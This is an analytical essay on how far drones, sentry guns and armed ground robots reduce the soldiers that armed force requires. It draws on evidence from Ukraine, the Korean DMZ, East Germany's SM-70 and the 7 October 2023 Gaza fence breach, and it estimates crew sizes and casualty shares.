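Michael Kofman, a military analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks videos of successful strikes have misled people. In Kofman and Evans's podcast *Update from the Battlefield* (2026), transcribed in Hvylya's *15 soldiers per kilometer*, he says it can take several drones to kill one soldier. A well-protected armoured vehicle may take 15 or more, and a tank often takes 30 or more.

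Autonomous navigation seems to raise drones' success rate substantially. In a March 2025 paper on Ukraine's AI-guided drones, discussed in the news article *Engines of war*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) put the rate at 10% to 20% when a pilot has to steer throughout and at 70% to 80% with autonomous navigation. If the true rates are 15% and 75%, and each attempt is independent, a unit would need 15 drones without autonomous navigation, or two with it, to have at least a 90% chance of a hit.

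Real attempts aren't independent, because whatever stopped the first drone will often stop the second. Bondar's figures also don't come from a controlled trial, and units may save their guided drones for targets that stand out. Even half the reported gain would considerably reduce the number of flights per hit.

Air defences are the main obstacle for long-range drones. RUSI estimates that only about 10% of Ukraine's strike drones get through Russian air defences and reach their targets (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December 2026 that his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, but he called the remaining 20% awful (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). An attacker can plan for such losses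 by sending more drones. The podcast with Kofman mentions 50 or more Gerans for a single target, and if the defenders stop 80% of 50 drones, ten arrive.

Weather affects drones more than shells, because a person or a machine has to see the target at the end of the drone's flight. On 13 November 2026 Russian troops attacked in fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk. Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 soldiers that day, down from 688 the day before, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. One day is weak evidence, but the fog's effect may have been larger than this 36% drop, since an attack brings soldiers into the open and should have raised the count.

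Cold weather has mixed effects on drone operations. Kofman told The New Times that flying conditions are poor in winter, but he also says in the podcast that bare trees and thermal cameras leave soldiers nowhere to hide until leaves return in April. Horowitz and colleagues write that Ukrainian troops increasingly move and resupply at night, in bad weather or under trees, when they are hardest for Russian drones to detect.

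### The share of casualties

Despite these misses, drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Watling and Reynolds attributed 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in 2024 to short-range drones. Estimates for casualties are higher. In January 2026, Latvia's Constitution Protection Bureau, an intelligence service, attributed 70% to 80% of deaths and injuries on both sides to drones, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Forces News' *Drone kills* gives up to 80% for Russian casualties. By mid-2026, Horowitz and colleagues were using 75% to 85% for the front line. Smith's figure, in the essay that DeLong reposted, is 96%.

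Ukraine also publishes absolute numbers. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that drones hit 35,000 Russian troops in December 2025, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*. The 2026 count had reached 302,000 casualties by late October, according to ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of Ukraine's military, alone hit more than 20,000 troops in November, according to Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026*.

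Casualty figures allow a rough check of these estimates. Britain's defence ministry estimated that 415,000 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously injured in 2025, or about 1,140 a day from all causes. Ukraine's count for 2026 is about 1,000 a day from drones alone. If Russia's total losses continued at the 2025 rate, drones caused nearly 90% of them, which is higher than most of the estimates but lower than Smith's. The share was lower if total losses rose.

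All these numbers deserve some suspicion, since most come from Ukraine or from governments that support it. Ukrainian units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them for equipment, so they have a reason to record everything. The ministry's figure for March 2026 is equivalent to about 5,100 strikes a day, while Kofman considered 6,000 to 8,000 a reasonable estimate of the number of FPV drones used each day that spring. If both figures were right and only FPV drones made the strikes, well over half of the drones would have hit something, which is hard to reconcile with his account of how many it takes to kill one soldier. Bomber drones that strike more than once, better guidance, or repeated hits on the same target may explain part of the discrepancy.

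Attributing each casualty to a single weapon is also misleading. A minefield may stop a vehicle that a drone then destroys, and a gun crew may fire at a position that a drone found. Drone casualties are also easier to record, because drones film their strikes and nobody may see where a shell lands in a wood or whom it hits. The errors probably run in both directions, but they are unlikely to be large enough to overturn the finding that drones cause more casualties than all other weapons combined.

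### Do drones decide battles?

Smith's essay argues that any military not built around drones is now obsolete. His main reason is cost. Azhnyuk puts an FPV drone at around $400 and a standard artillery shell at about $4,000, and notes that the shell also needs an expensive and vulnerable gun. Smith's most striking evidence is a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025. About ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles in roughly half a day and carried out 30 other strikes. One participant recalled that the NATO troops had walked around and parked their vehicles without any disguise, so the result is weaker evidence of what drones would do to an army that had prepared for them.

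Smith is less reliable on quantities. He says that Ukraine went from using a few thousand FPV drones a day to about 60,000 within a year. That rate comes to about 22 million a year, whereas Horowitz and colleagues expect Ukraine to produce five to six million robotic systems of all kinds in 2026. His 96% figure may come from a better source, but it warrants the same caution.

Kofman gives drones a central role without relying on such numbers. He says most of the fighting is now between drone units, which try to drive each other back with help from artillery. When one side's drone units have to withdraw, its infantry lose their cover and the front shifts. Ukraine has about 15 infantrymen per kilometre of front, compared with around a thousand for the armies that fought on the same ground in the Second World War. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) likewise credits FPV drones with clearing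 massed infantry from the front, pushing artillery back and making mechanised assaults nearly impossible.

But Meduza's analysts warn that an advantage in drones is not the same as a strategic breakthrough, which neither side had achieved by May 2026. The Latvian service thinks drones make a breakthrough less likely. Other weapons also contribute to the stalemate. Kofman attributes the difficulty of moving to mines, prepared defences and artillery as well as drones. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces routinely lay mines along the expected route while the enemy is still gathering for an attack. A Hoover Institution essay argues that armies still need armour because machine guns and artillery still stop unprotected infantry from crossing the zone that drones dominate.

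RUSI's researchers are the most reluctant to treat drones as a replacement for other weapons. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* describes drones as one part of a system that also includes more accurate artillery and weapons that aircraft launch from a distance. In Forces News' *Western militaries should not rely heavily on drones like Ukraine, Rusi says*, Justin Bronk says drones do not replace high-end weapons. These researchers are partly advising Western militaries, which have air forces that Ukraine lacks, so their advice is not conclusive evidence of what drones have done in Ukraine.

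The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because killing soldiers and holding ground are different tasks. Drones now do most of the killing, but Smith accepts that armies can't yet hold territory without people, even if those people spend months hiding in dugouts. DeLong broadly agrees with Smith that an army skilled with drones can wear down one that isn't, but he doesn't know what war will look like when both sides are skilled. Ukraine and Russia are already close to that point. Kofman judged them roughly equal at the front by the end of 2025, and neither could break through.

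### A machine share that was already high

Premise 2 is true in the air, and machines already do a far larger share of the work in armed force than in many factory jobs. A drone's pilot only tells it where to fly and what to hit. In car factories, robots do nearly all the welding, but people still install much of the wiring.

However, machine share was high long before drones. A shell does all the damage once its crew has fired it, and artillery caused most of the casualties of the First World War, yet armies still put millions of men in trenches. Machine share hardly rises when a drone kills a soldier whom a shell would once have killed, or when software takes over the last 500 metres of a drone's flight from its pilot. Such software may greatly change how many drones and pilots each hit requires, but that is a change in crew need.

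## Sentry guns, remote weapon stations and armed ground robots

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy on land. A drone flies over the mud, ditches and walls that stop a vehicle, and its job ends once it has attacked. But armies often want a gun on the ground to keep people out of a place, perhaps for years. The easiest way to automate this job is to fix the gun in place, as South Korea and Israel did long before Ukraine sent armed robots into battle.

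### How a sentry gun works

A sentry gun needs recognition and aim, but no dexterity. Its cameras and heat sensors scan the ground in front of it. When something moves, software uses its heat and motion to classify it as a person or not, and the mount turns to keep the gun pointed at it. The gun or an operator then challenges the intruder over a loudspeaker. Depending on the response, the operator or the machine decides whether to fire.

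Sentry guns built to shoot people are rare. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found only three models.

| Gun | Maker | Completed | Reported use | Who fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGR-A1 | Samsung, South Korea | 2006 | Trials in South Korea, Afghanistan and Iraq | Operator, though some accounts describe an automatic mode |
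| Sentry Tech | Rafael, Israel | 2007 | Gaza border | Operator |
| Super aEgis II | DODAAM, South Korea | 2010 | Air bases and other sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Operator, though the gun can also fire automatically |

SIPRI suggests that "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems" would be a more accurate name for these guns, because their automation is mainly used for surveillance. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. But all three guns rely mostly on heat and movement, so they can't tell a soldier from a civilian. For decades, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. Missiles are easier to recognize, since hardly anything else flies at a ship so fast.

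The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ* points out that a stationary gun avoids the problems with power, communications and traction that mobile robots face. A cable can supply electricity and carry the video, so the gun needs no battery or radio link. The owners can also clear the bushes, measure distances in advance and forbid everyone to enter. Until someone attacks, a guarded strip is therefore a controlled setting, like a factory floor.

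Forbidding entry matters most, because detecting whether anyone is there is easier than judging whether a person is an enemy. But a fixed gun can't pursue anybody, and an enemy can locate it and plan around it.

### The SGR-A1 on the Korean border

The border between the two Koreas suits such a gun better than almost anywhere else. The Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) is a strip about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, centred on the Military Demarcation Line. Almost no civilians live there, and soldiers watch it day and night. The South Korean government began funding a robot sentry in 2003. Samsung Techwin, now part of the Hanwha group, developed it with Korea University and had prototypes by 2006. Some people initially hoped such robots would let the government shorten young men's two years of military service.

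According to *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), the SGR-A1 uses a low-light camera and pattern-recognition software to distinguish people from animals and objects. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) reports that it can spot a person about two miles away by day and one mile at night, and hit someone up to 800 metres away with a light machine gun. Other published descriptions give its sensors a range of 4 kilometres by day and 2 at night. It can also issue a spoken warning and recognise raised hands as surrender.

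The South Korean army started a trial of armed sentry robots in mid-2010. Gizmodo's *South Korea’s DMZ Sentry Robot Is Licensed to Kill* put the price at $330,000 and reported that people in a remote command centre controlled the machine gun and grenade launcher. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) reported that the trial was at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ, and that the army would install the robots along the whole border if the trial succeeded.

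Whether the SGR-A1 could ever fire by itself is disputed. Velez-Green collects the evidence that it could. In 2007 Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's development team, said that a human "should" make the final decision to shoot, from which Velez-Green infers that the robot could make that decision itself. A California Polytechnic State University report for the US Office of Naval Research also described an automatic mode, as did the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations. Samsung denied that the robot could fire by itself, insisting in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said the robots could not automatically fire at what they detected.

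Yoo's remark is weak evidence, because an engineer might use the same words to explain why his team had left the ability out. The news reports may also have copied one another. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons and so had a strong motive to say the robot could fire on its own, wrote that it fires if a human grants the command. SIPRI likewise reports that it only alerts an operator, who takes over. Velez-Green himself concludes that we can't be sure, and adds that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to an automatic mode after the bad publicity. The trial guns were probably remote-controlled, even if their software allowed automatic fire.

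Judging by the Super aEgis II, this distinction may be only a matter of settings. DODAAM designed the gun to carry out every step automatically, including questioning the intruder. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company created three modes. An operator either enters a password and fires the gun, supervises it and can override it, or leaves it to work unsupervised. According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen the password mode. The choice was therefore political rather than technical, and a government that didn't want an operator who could refuse to fire could presumably change the mode without buying a new weapon.

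Accounts conflict on what happened to the SGR-A1. In 2015 Velez-Green wrote that several were reportedly in operation. In 2017 SIPRI listed the gun as retired and said that South Korea had never fielded it inside the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. The 2010 trial may be consistent with this if the guns stood just outside the zone's southern boundary, where one report at the time placed them. No public evidence shows that the army still uses them.

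SGR-A1 sentry guns did not replace South Korea's human border guards. If each gun covers 800 metres to either side, about 160 would span the border on flat ground, at a cost of roughly $53 million. SIPRI reports that each gun needed an operator and a commander, so four shifts would take about 1,300 people. Yet South Korea still had some 22,000 soldiers guarding the line in 2026. Korea's hills would leave blind spots and require many more guns, but the price is still very unlikely to have stopped the project. Guards also patrol, repair fences and investigate alarms, which a fixed gun can't do.

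### South Korea's plan to guard the border with 6,000 soldiers

South Korea is now trying again because its supply of conscripts is shrinking. Its active forces fell from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). According to the Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026), the number of conscripts is expected to fall from 220,000 in 2025 to around 160,000 in the coming years. The defence ministry therefore plans to cut the number of border guards from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040, or from about 88 per kilometre to 24. Defence minister Ahn Gyu-back said it was "physically impossible" to keep lining the fence with hundreds of thousands of troops.

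Most of the plan is about surveillance. In Asia Business Daily's *Army to Equip Soldiers with Drones Like Rifles*, army chief Kim Kyu-ha says the army could not at first apply AI to its border surveillance system, but is now installing it in two divisions. He expects robots that can strike to follow. The ministry also wants more mobile units that can respond to an alarm. According to Hwang (2026), in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI*, the army intends to create brigades that only guard the border. Park (2026), in South Korea's *Segye Ilbo*, reports that it will first form guard units within divisions and then a brigade for each corps.

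One rebuilt guard post will come closest to the original idea of the SGR-A1. Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* reports that no soldiers will live there in peacetime. It will have a surveillance tower with cameras, laser sensors and foliage-penetrating radar, as well as remote-controlled machine guns and grenade launchers. The army expects to finish it in 2029. The post is inside the DMZ, so the armistice's ban on weapons there can't be an absolute obstacle to such guns. North Korea has already brought heavy weapons into its own rebuilt posts.

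Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* casts doubt on the whole plan. The military estimates that it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, but its data centres and research agency have only around 500. Security rules bar it from renting computing from commercial cloud companies, and it lacks the space and electricity for many more chips of its own. The objection is weaker than it appears because the estimate seems to cover military AI in general. Detecting a person in a video takes far less computing than training a large model, and the SGR-A1 could already detect people in 2010.

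Mobile robots, unlike fixed guns, could also stray across a border. After a North Korean landmine injured three South Korean soldiers in the DMZ on 21 September 2026, General Kim proposed sending robots and drones on such dangerous missions instead of soldiers. *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (Bahk, 2026) reports that officials are studying how to do this safely, because a machine might cross the demarcation line by accident.

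### Velez-Green's argument that such guns deter

Velez-Green argues that a sentry gun can make war less likely, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons fear that states will go to war more readily if they risk machines instead of soldiers. Governments often start wars when they expect to gain from them and think they have a good chance of winning, and a stronger defence lowers that chance. Human guards get tired, bored and frightened. A gun that raises the alarm faster helps the defenders, even if a person still has to fire it.

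He thinks a gun that fires by itself under supervision would deter even more. Operators watching several guns could lose track of attackers who came in waves or at many points at once, and a sniper might escape while an operator approves the shot. Seoul is only 35 miles from the border, so the defenders have to hold the border until reinforcements arrive. The gun is also too short-ranged and immobile to help South Korea invade, so North Korea has less reason to see it as a threat.

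The argument works better for raids than for an invasion. As The Register noted, a North Korean infantry battalion could easily destroy a stationary light machine gun, even without tanks or artillery, so in a full war the SGR-A1 would serve mainly as a tripwire. It might be a poor one, because soldiers at a border deter partly through the strong pressure their deaths would put on their government to fight back, and a wrecked machine doesn't create the same pressure.

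Automatic fire is also riskier than Velez-Green thinks. He accepts that the sensors can't tell combatants from civilians, and that an operator could probably switch the gun off only after the first wrongful shooting. He would therefore use automatic fire only where no innocent people go. He reports that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, and thinks this is reasonable because most refugees from North Korea travel through China. But a few North Koreans do defect on foot across the DMZ, as a soldier did in August 2024, and the mine explosion in 2026 shows that South Korean soldiers go there too. A single mistaken shooting at such a tense border might start the fighting that the gun was meant to prevent.

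The remaining argument is mostly about surveillance. If machines detect intruders sooner and more reliably than bored conscripts, South Korea gains much of the deterrent effect while people still decide whether to fire.

Velez-Green proposes that governments show their guns are defensive by making them stationary and limiting their range. This may reassure a neighbouring state, but it does nothing to reassure the people who live behind the guns.

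### The SM-70, a weapon against a state's own citizens

East Germany had automated a border against its own people decades earlier. In the early 1970s it began fitting its fence with West Germany with the SM-70, a device that sprayed steel fragments along the fence when someone trying to escape touched a wire. By the usual count there were about 60,000, covering some 440 kilometres of the border.

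Like a mine, the SM-70 was an autonomous weapon, even though it had no camera or software and could not tell a person from a deer. A trip wire fired it without an operator, so it did not depend on a border guard who might aim to miss or flee to the West himself. None of the South Korean guns has had this kind of independence in practice.

But that independence was very narrow. East Germany still needed tens of thousands of border troops, some of whom had to install and maintain the devices. The devices could only stop people from crossing one line. They couldn't find out who was planning to escape, bring anyone back for trial or make anybody work.

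Outside pressure also mattered. The devices embarrassed a government that wanted international recognition, especially after Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner, removed two from the fence in 1976 and one appeared in the West German press. East German agents shot him dead when he returned for another. East Germany took down the last of the devices in 1984, the year after West German banks lent it a billion marks with their government's backing, but kept the border closed for another five years.

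The SM-70 is good evidence that force against citizens can be automatic without AI or dexterous robots. It is weaker evidence that a ruler can do without guards, because fences, minefields and patrols did much to stop people crossing the border before, during and after its use.

### The Gaza fence on 7 October 2023

Israel installed Sentry Tech guns in small armoured turrets several hundred metres apart along its fence with Gaza. Soldiers call the system "sees-fires". An operator in a control room, often a young woman doing her military service, watches the cameras and can open fire once a superior approves. In 2021 Israel completed a new barrier with radar, more cameras and underground sensors.

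On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies attacked many points along the fence at once. Small drones dropped explosives on remote-controlled guns, cameras and communications masts, and snipers shot at other cameras. Many operators could no longer see the fence or fire the guns. Attackers broke through in dozens of places and overran nearby bases, including the one at Nahal Oz, where they killed or abducted more than 20 of the soldiers who watched the cameras. About 1,200 people died in Israel that day.

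Israeli intelligence had also misread the warnings, including some from the women at the screens, and few troops were close enough to respond. A line of infantry might have lost to a surprise attack on that scale too. But the guns all depended on a communications network, so damage to a few masts could stop undamaged guns from firing, whereas a soldier whose radio fails can still see and shoot.

Software that fired without an operator would have removed the dependence on the network but not on cameras, and it would have endangered the farmers and protesters who often come near that fence. More soldiers in reserve would have helped in either case. South Korea's plan includes mobile units, but they will have to reach a breach before the attackers exploit it, and there will be fewer soldiers in total.

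The attack also complicates the idea that machines favour the ruler over the ruled. Attackers, too, need little dexterity to operate a cheap drone. People in a blockaded territory disabled some of the world's most advanced border defences, although they were an organised armed force with years to prepare rather than an unarmed crowd.

### Remote weapon stations

Many armies fit vehicles with remotely controlled gun mounts called remote weapon stations. Before these, a soldier usually had to stand in an open hatch to fire a machine gun from the roof of an armoured car. With a remote weapon station, the gunner sits inside, finds the target on a screen and fires with a hand control. Motors keep the gun steady while the vehicle moves, and some models can follow a target once the gunner has selected it. The US Army has fitted thousands of its vehicles with a model called CROWS, many of them during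 the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

Remote weapon stations make gunners safer and more accurate, but they hardly change how many people an army needs. The vehicle still has a driver, a commander and a gunner, and a person still decides on every shot. Reloading and clearing jams are still done by hand, and somebody usually has to climb out to do them.

Remote weapon stations matter more as a component of other systems. A station on a tower, cabled to a control room, is a sentry gun like the ones South Korea plans for its rebuilt post, and a station on a small tracked chassis with a radio is an armed ground robot. The gunner's job is much the same in all three, apart from the distance to the gun.

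### Ukraine's armed ground robots

Unlike a gun at a fixed post, a ground robot has to carry its own power, find a way through craters and keep in touch with its operator while an enemy hunts for it. Ukraine nevertheless uses ground robots on a large scale. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives the mission total for August 2026, which covers supply runs and evacuations of the wounded as well as combat.

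Ukraine uses ground robots mainly because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that many front-line units are at only 50% to 60% of full strength, and that in some sectors no more than 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. Ukraine fills the gaps with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery. Its Third Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its front-line troops with robots by the end of 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

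Better communications made the fighting robots possible. Starlink satellite terminals keep operators connected for much longer than ordinary radio, which is easy to jam (Noone 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*). Russia lost its military access to Starlink in February 2026. Robert Tollast of RUSI warned Noone that Ukraine's advantage may not last, because Russia is working with China on ways to block the service.

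#### A position held for 45 days

In the best-known case, a Droid TW 12.7 robot armed with a heavy machine gun held a position against Russian attacks for 45 days. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes it as holding the line remotely, "two days at a time". Its crew had to service and reload it after each stint, about 22 times in all. Unless a second robot took over, the position had no gun while the first was away.

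This is the strongest evidence that a machine can hold ground, though the robot did so only in a limited sense. Like a sentry gun, it made the approach too dangerous to cross, but it couldn't dig a better shelter, repair itself or check a nearby cellar for someone who had crept in overnight. It was also an exceptional success, and a robot that lasted only an afternoon would not have made the news.

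Ukraine says it struck over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, and that the losses have forced Russia to use troops and armoured vehicles for supply runs instead (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The Ukrainian General Staff's separate count is only 3,213 since 2022. The two figures must measure different things, perhaps hits and confirmed losses, because the total since 2022 can't be smaller than the total for 2026 alone. Even the lower figure suggests that a slow machine in the open is an easy target for drones.

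#### The attack near Dobropillya

Five Russian soldiers slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied a few small buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Ukrainian operators killed all five using three aerial drones and two ground robots armed with large-calibre machine guns. The operation needed no troops nearby, according to Noone.

The case shows that machines can retake a position, not just defend one. But the five men they fought were isolated behind Ukraine's own lines and had no drone units to protect them. Killing the people in a building is also easier than clearing it, which requires checking each room to see who is there and whether they are armed. A closed door or a flight of stairs may stop a ground robot, and The Jerusalem Post reports that these robots struggle with physical obstacles and can't clear a building or a trench as an infantry team can.

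#### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian military channels on Telegram reported a much larger attack near Lyman by Ukraine's Third Army Corps. *Nove razsežnosti vojne*, a Slovenian news report, traces the account to a pro-war channel called Voyenny Osvedomitel and describes the clash as possibly the largest between ground robots ever filmed. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* gives the force's reported composition as two robots with automatic grenade launchers, 18 with two anti-tank launchers each, and eight meant to blow themselves up.

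The assault failed. Russian sources said their forces had repelled it, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won. The numbers come from the Russian side, which had a reason to inflate them but also called the assault a worrying development. Axe doesn't think the defeat matters much, because Ukraine can replace its losses many times over and a later attack could succeed.

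Even if these 28 robots had broken through, they could not have stayed for long. The 18 robots with anti-tank launchers had 36 shots between them, because each launcher fires only once, and each exploding robot could attack only once. After that, only the two grenade launchers could have kept firing, until they ran out of ammunition. Soldiers or other robots would have had to follow to hold the position.

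#### Why the robots still have drivers

Making ground robots autonomous would protect them from jamming, as it does for drones. Tollast expects Ukraine to solve the problem eventually. For now, according to Noone, even robots with the latest vision systems have difficulty crossing the churned-up ground between the armies. Unlike a drone, which can fly straight towards its target, a ground robot has to assess whether mud will bear its weight. Although this is a problem of movement rather than dexterity, it has kept ground robots well behind drones.

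Legs might help ground robots climb rubble and stairs, but they would not help them open a locked door or search a prisoner. Tollast thinks four-legged robots are much more likely to appear at the front than humanoid ones, which the Ukrainian army considers heavy, expensive and prone to falling over.

Premise 2 therefore holds on land for keeping people out of open ground, but much less well for taking a defended position or controlling what happens inside buildings. A government that only wanted to keep a city square empty would be using the robots for the task they already do best. The robots near Lyman lost to Russian drones, and unarmed protesters would not have drones. Robots in a city would also have paved roads, nearby chargers and a working phone network.

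## The people these weapons still need

Even with a charger nearby, a robot guarding a city square would need somebody to plug it in, load its gun and decide whom it may shoot. Premise 3 of the inversion claim is that the number of people such weapons need can become small even without dexterous robots. These people do three kinds of work. Judging means deciding whom to attack and telling friend from foe. Operating means flying, driving, aiming and firing. Sustaining means loading, charging and repairing the weapons, supplying the troops and bringing back the wounded.

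Judging takes no dexterity. An FPV pilot operates his drone with his thumbs, but the control stick only turns his decisions into radio commands, which software can send without a stick. Most of the handwork is in sustaining the weapons, because somebody has to connect, tighten and replace physical parts.

### Crews for large drones, small drones and ground robots

The United States has flown Predator and Reaper drones in "combat air patrols", each of which keeps one aircraft in the air around the clock. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* put the number of people behind each patrol at about 170. RUSI's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a guest commentary by Richard Drake, gives a figure of up to 150 to 200 for older large drones. These people include pilots, camera operators, mechanics, intelligence staff and weather forecasters, and the U.S. Air Force counts more than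 30 career fields among them. At 170 people per patrol, the Air Force would have needed about 10,200 people when it was flying 60 patrols a day.

A drone patrol needs more people per mission than an F-16 fighter, but fewer for each hour in the air. An F-16 mission needs fewer than 100 people and lasts perhaps four hours, while the drone patrol lasts all day. If each group supports one mission a day, the fighter needs about 25 people for every hour in the air and the drone about seven.

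Many of these people never touch the aircraft. A patrol by the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, took around 260 people, about 160 of whom analysed its pictures. Software that did all the analysis would cut the total to about 100 without automating any manual work. The rest would be harder to remove. In AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander*, Lieutenant General James Slife complains that the Reaper needs a separate crew on site for take-offs and landings, even though its pilots sit in Nevada.

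Small drones need far fewer people, but more than the single pilot described in popular accounts. RSI Europe, which makes drones and trains their crews, describes the team behind an FPV drone. The table lists the team's members by kind of work, with a rough estimate of the dexterity each job takes.

| Person | Main task | Kind of work | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the drone by its camera | Operating | At the controls only |
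| Navigator | Leads the team and guides the pilot | Judging and operating | Hardly any |
| Explosives engineer | Prepares and arms the drone | Sustaining | High |
| Relay pilot, if needed | Flies a second drone that passes on the signal | Operating and sustaining | Some, for batteries |
| Driver, if the team moves | Moves people and equipment | Sustaining | Some |
| Reconnaissance team of two or three | Finds targets with another drone | Judging and operating | Some, for the launch |

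A full FPV drone team has at least five people, and a mobile team with a relay drone may have eight. The navigator needs the most experience and may direct the pilot to a target the pilot never sees. The explosives engineer often has the most dangerous job, because he has to leave cover to do it. RSI Europe says that until swarms mature, six FPV drones require six full teams. It sells training for these roles, so it has a reason to insist on all of them, but it concedes that smaller teams can work, though more slowly and with more mistakes.

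Crews for ground robots are much less well documented, so their size has to be estimated from the work they do. The machine-gun robot that held a Ukrainian position for 45 days went back for service every two days. If operators watched through its cameras around the clock in eight-hour shifts, it needed three of them, and perhaps two more people to reload and repair it. Five soldiers could have kept a machine gun manned in the same trench, so on this estimate the robot kept its crew out of danger but hardly reduced their number.

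### How many people does one strike take?

Ukraine's drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, publishes enough figures to estimate roughly how much labor each target hit takes. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, reported about 350,000 targets hit in the 358 days to 4 June 2026, or 978 a day, according to the Ukrainian news site prm.ua (2026). RBC-Ukraine gives the branch's size as 2.5% of the armed forces. Assuming the armed forces have 900,000 people, the branch has 22,500, so each target hit took about 23 days of one person's work. The branch also counted just over 100,000 Russian casualties in the period, or about 80 person-days each.

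Counting only the people near the launch site gives a much lower result. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months on an FPV team in the Donbas and recorded how its sorties went. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of them hit the intended target. If a strike team of three and a reconnaissance team of two flew four sorties a day at that rate, they would hit about 1.7 targets, using about three person-days per target.

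Some of the gap between three and 23 comes from the assumptions. The branch flies many missions that are not attacks, and Jajcay's team mostly hit targets that another weapon had already struck. But much of the gap must come from people the smaller count leaves out, such as mechanics, instructors, headquarters staff and crews on leave. If software let one team fly ten drones at once, the three days would shrink to 0.3, but the total would fall only from 23 to about 20 unless the other work shrank too. That work probably would shrink somewhat, because some of those other people are also pilots.

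Jajcay's account suggests why sustaining drones takes so many people. About a quarter of his team's drones had a fault that prevented take-off, which the team usually found only while preparing to launch. Sometimes a software update fixed the fault. If not, the team often stripped the drone for parts. Drake also quotes an estimate by two other RUSI researchers that drones' software, sensors and radios need updating every six to 12 weeks. Better manufacturing would reduce the faults, but drones will still need updates as long as the enemy keeps changing its jammers.

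Whether drones have reduced the number of crew needed depends on the weapon they replace. Jajcay thought a good mortar crew could do most of his drone team's work faster and more cheaply, in under five minutes instead of about 15, and in weather that grounded drones. He left, however, before automatic final guidance became common. RBC-Ukraine reports that the drone branch caused around a third of Russian losses over the year, about 13 times its share of Ukrainian personnel. That comparison overstates what the branch achieved alone, since infantry, artillery and minefields held the Russians where drones could find them.

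Even if each result takes fewer people, the total may grow. So far, armies have used drones to do more damage rather than to cut personnel. Ukraine's drone forces had 2.2% of the country's military personnel in January 2026 and plan to reach 5%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit, $20 billion in damage* (2026). Russia's drone force grew from 86,000 people at the start of 2026 to 114,000 by 1 May, with a target of 168,000 by the end of the year, Brovdi says in the Kyiv Independent (2026).

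The branch's need for crew may have fallen slightly, based on its own counts. It hit 50,238 Russian soldiers in its first seven months, according to Euromaidan Press, and its June total implies about 50,000 more in the next five. If it had 2.2% of 900,000 people in the first period and 2.5% in the second, each soldier hit took about 82 person-days in the first and 68 in the second. The two counts may define a hit slightly differently, so the true change could be smaller or larger.

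### Robots that mostly carry

On land, machines have taken over some of the supply and evacuation work before most of the fighting. Lesia Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (War on the Rocks, September 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots had completed more than 100,000 front-line missions that year by 20 August. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95% of tasks were supply or evacuation, and 2% were combat. Another unit, Khartiia, also says supply is its robots' most important job. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take on labour and do little to make the army more lethal.

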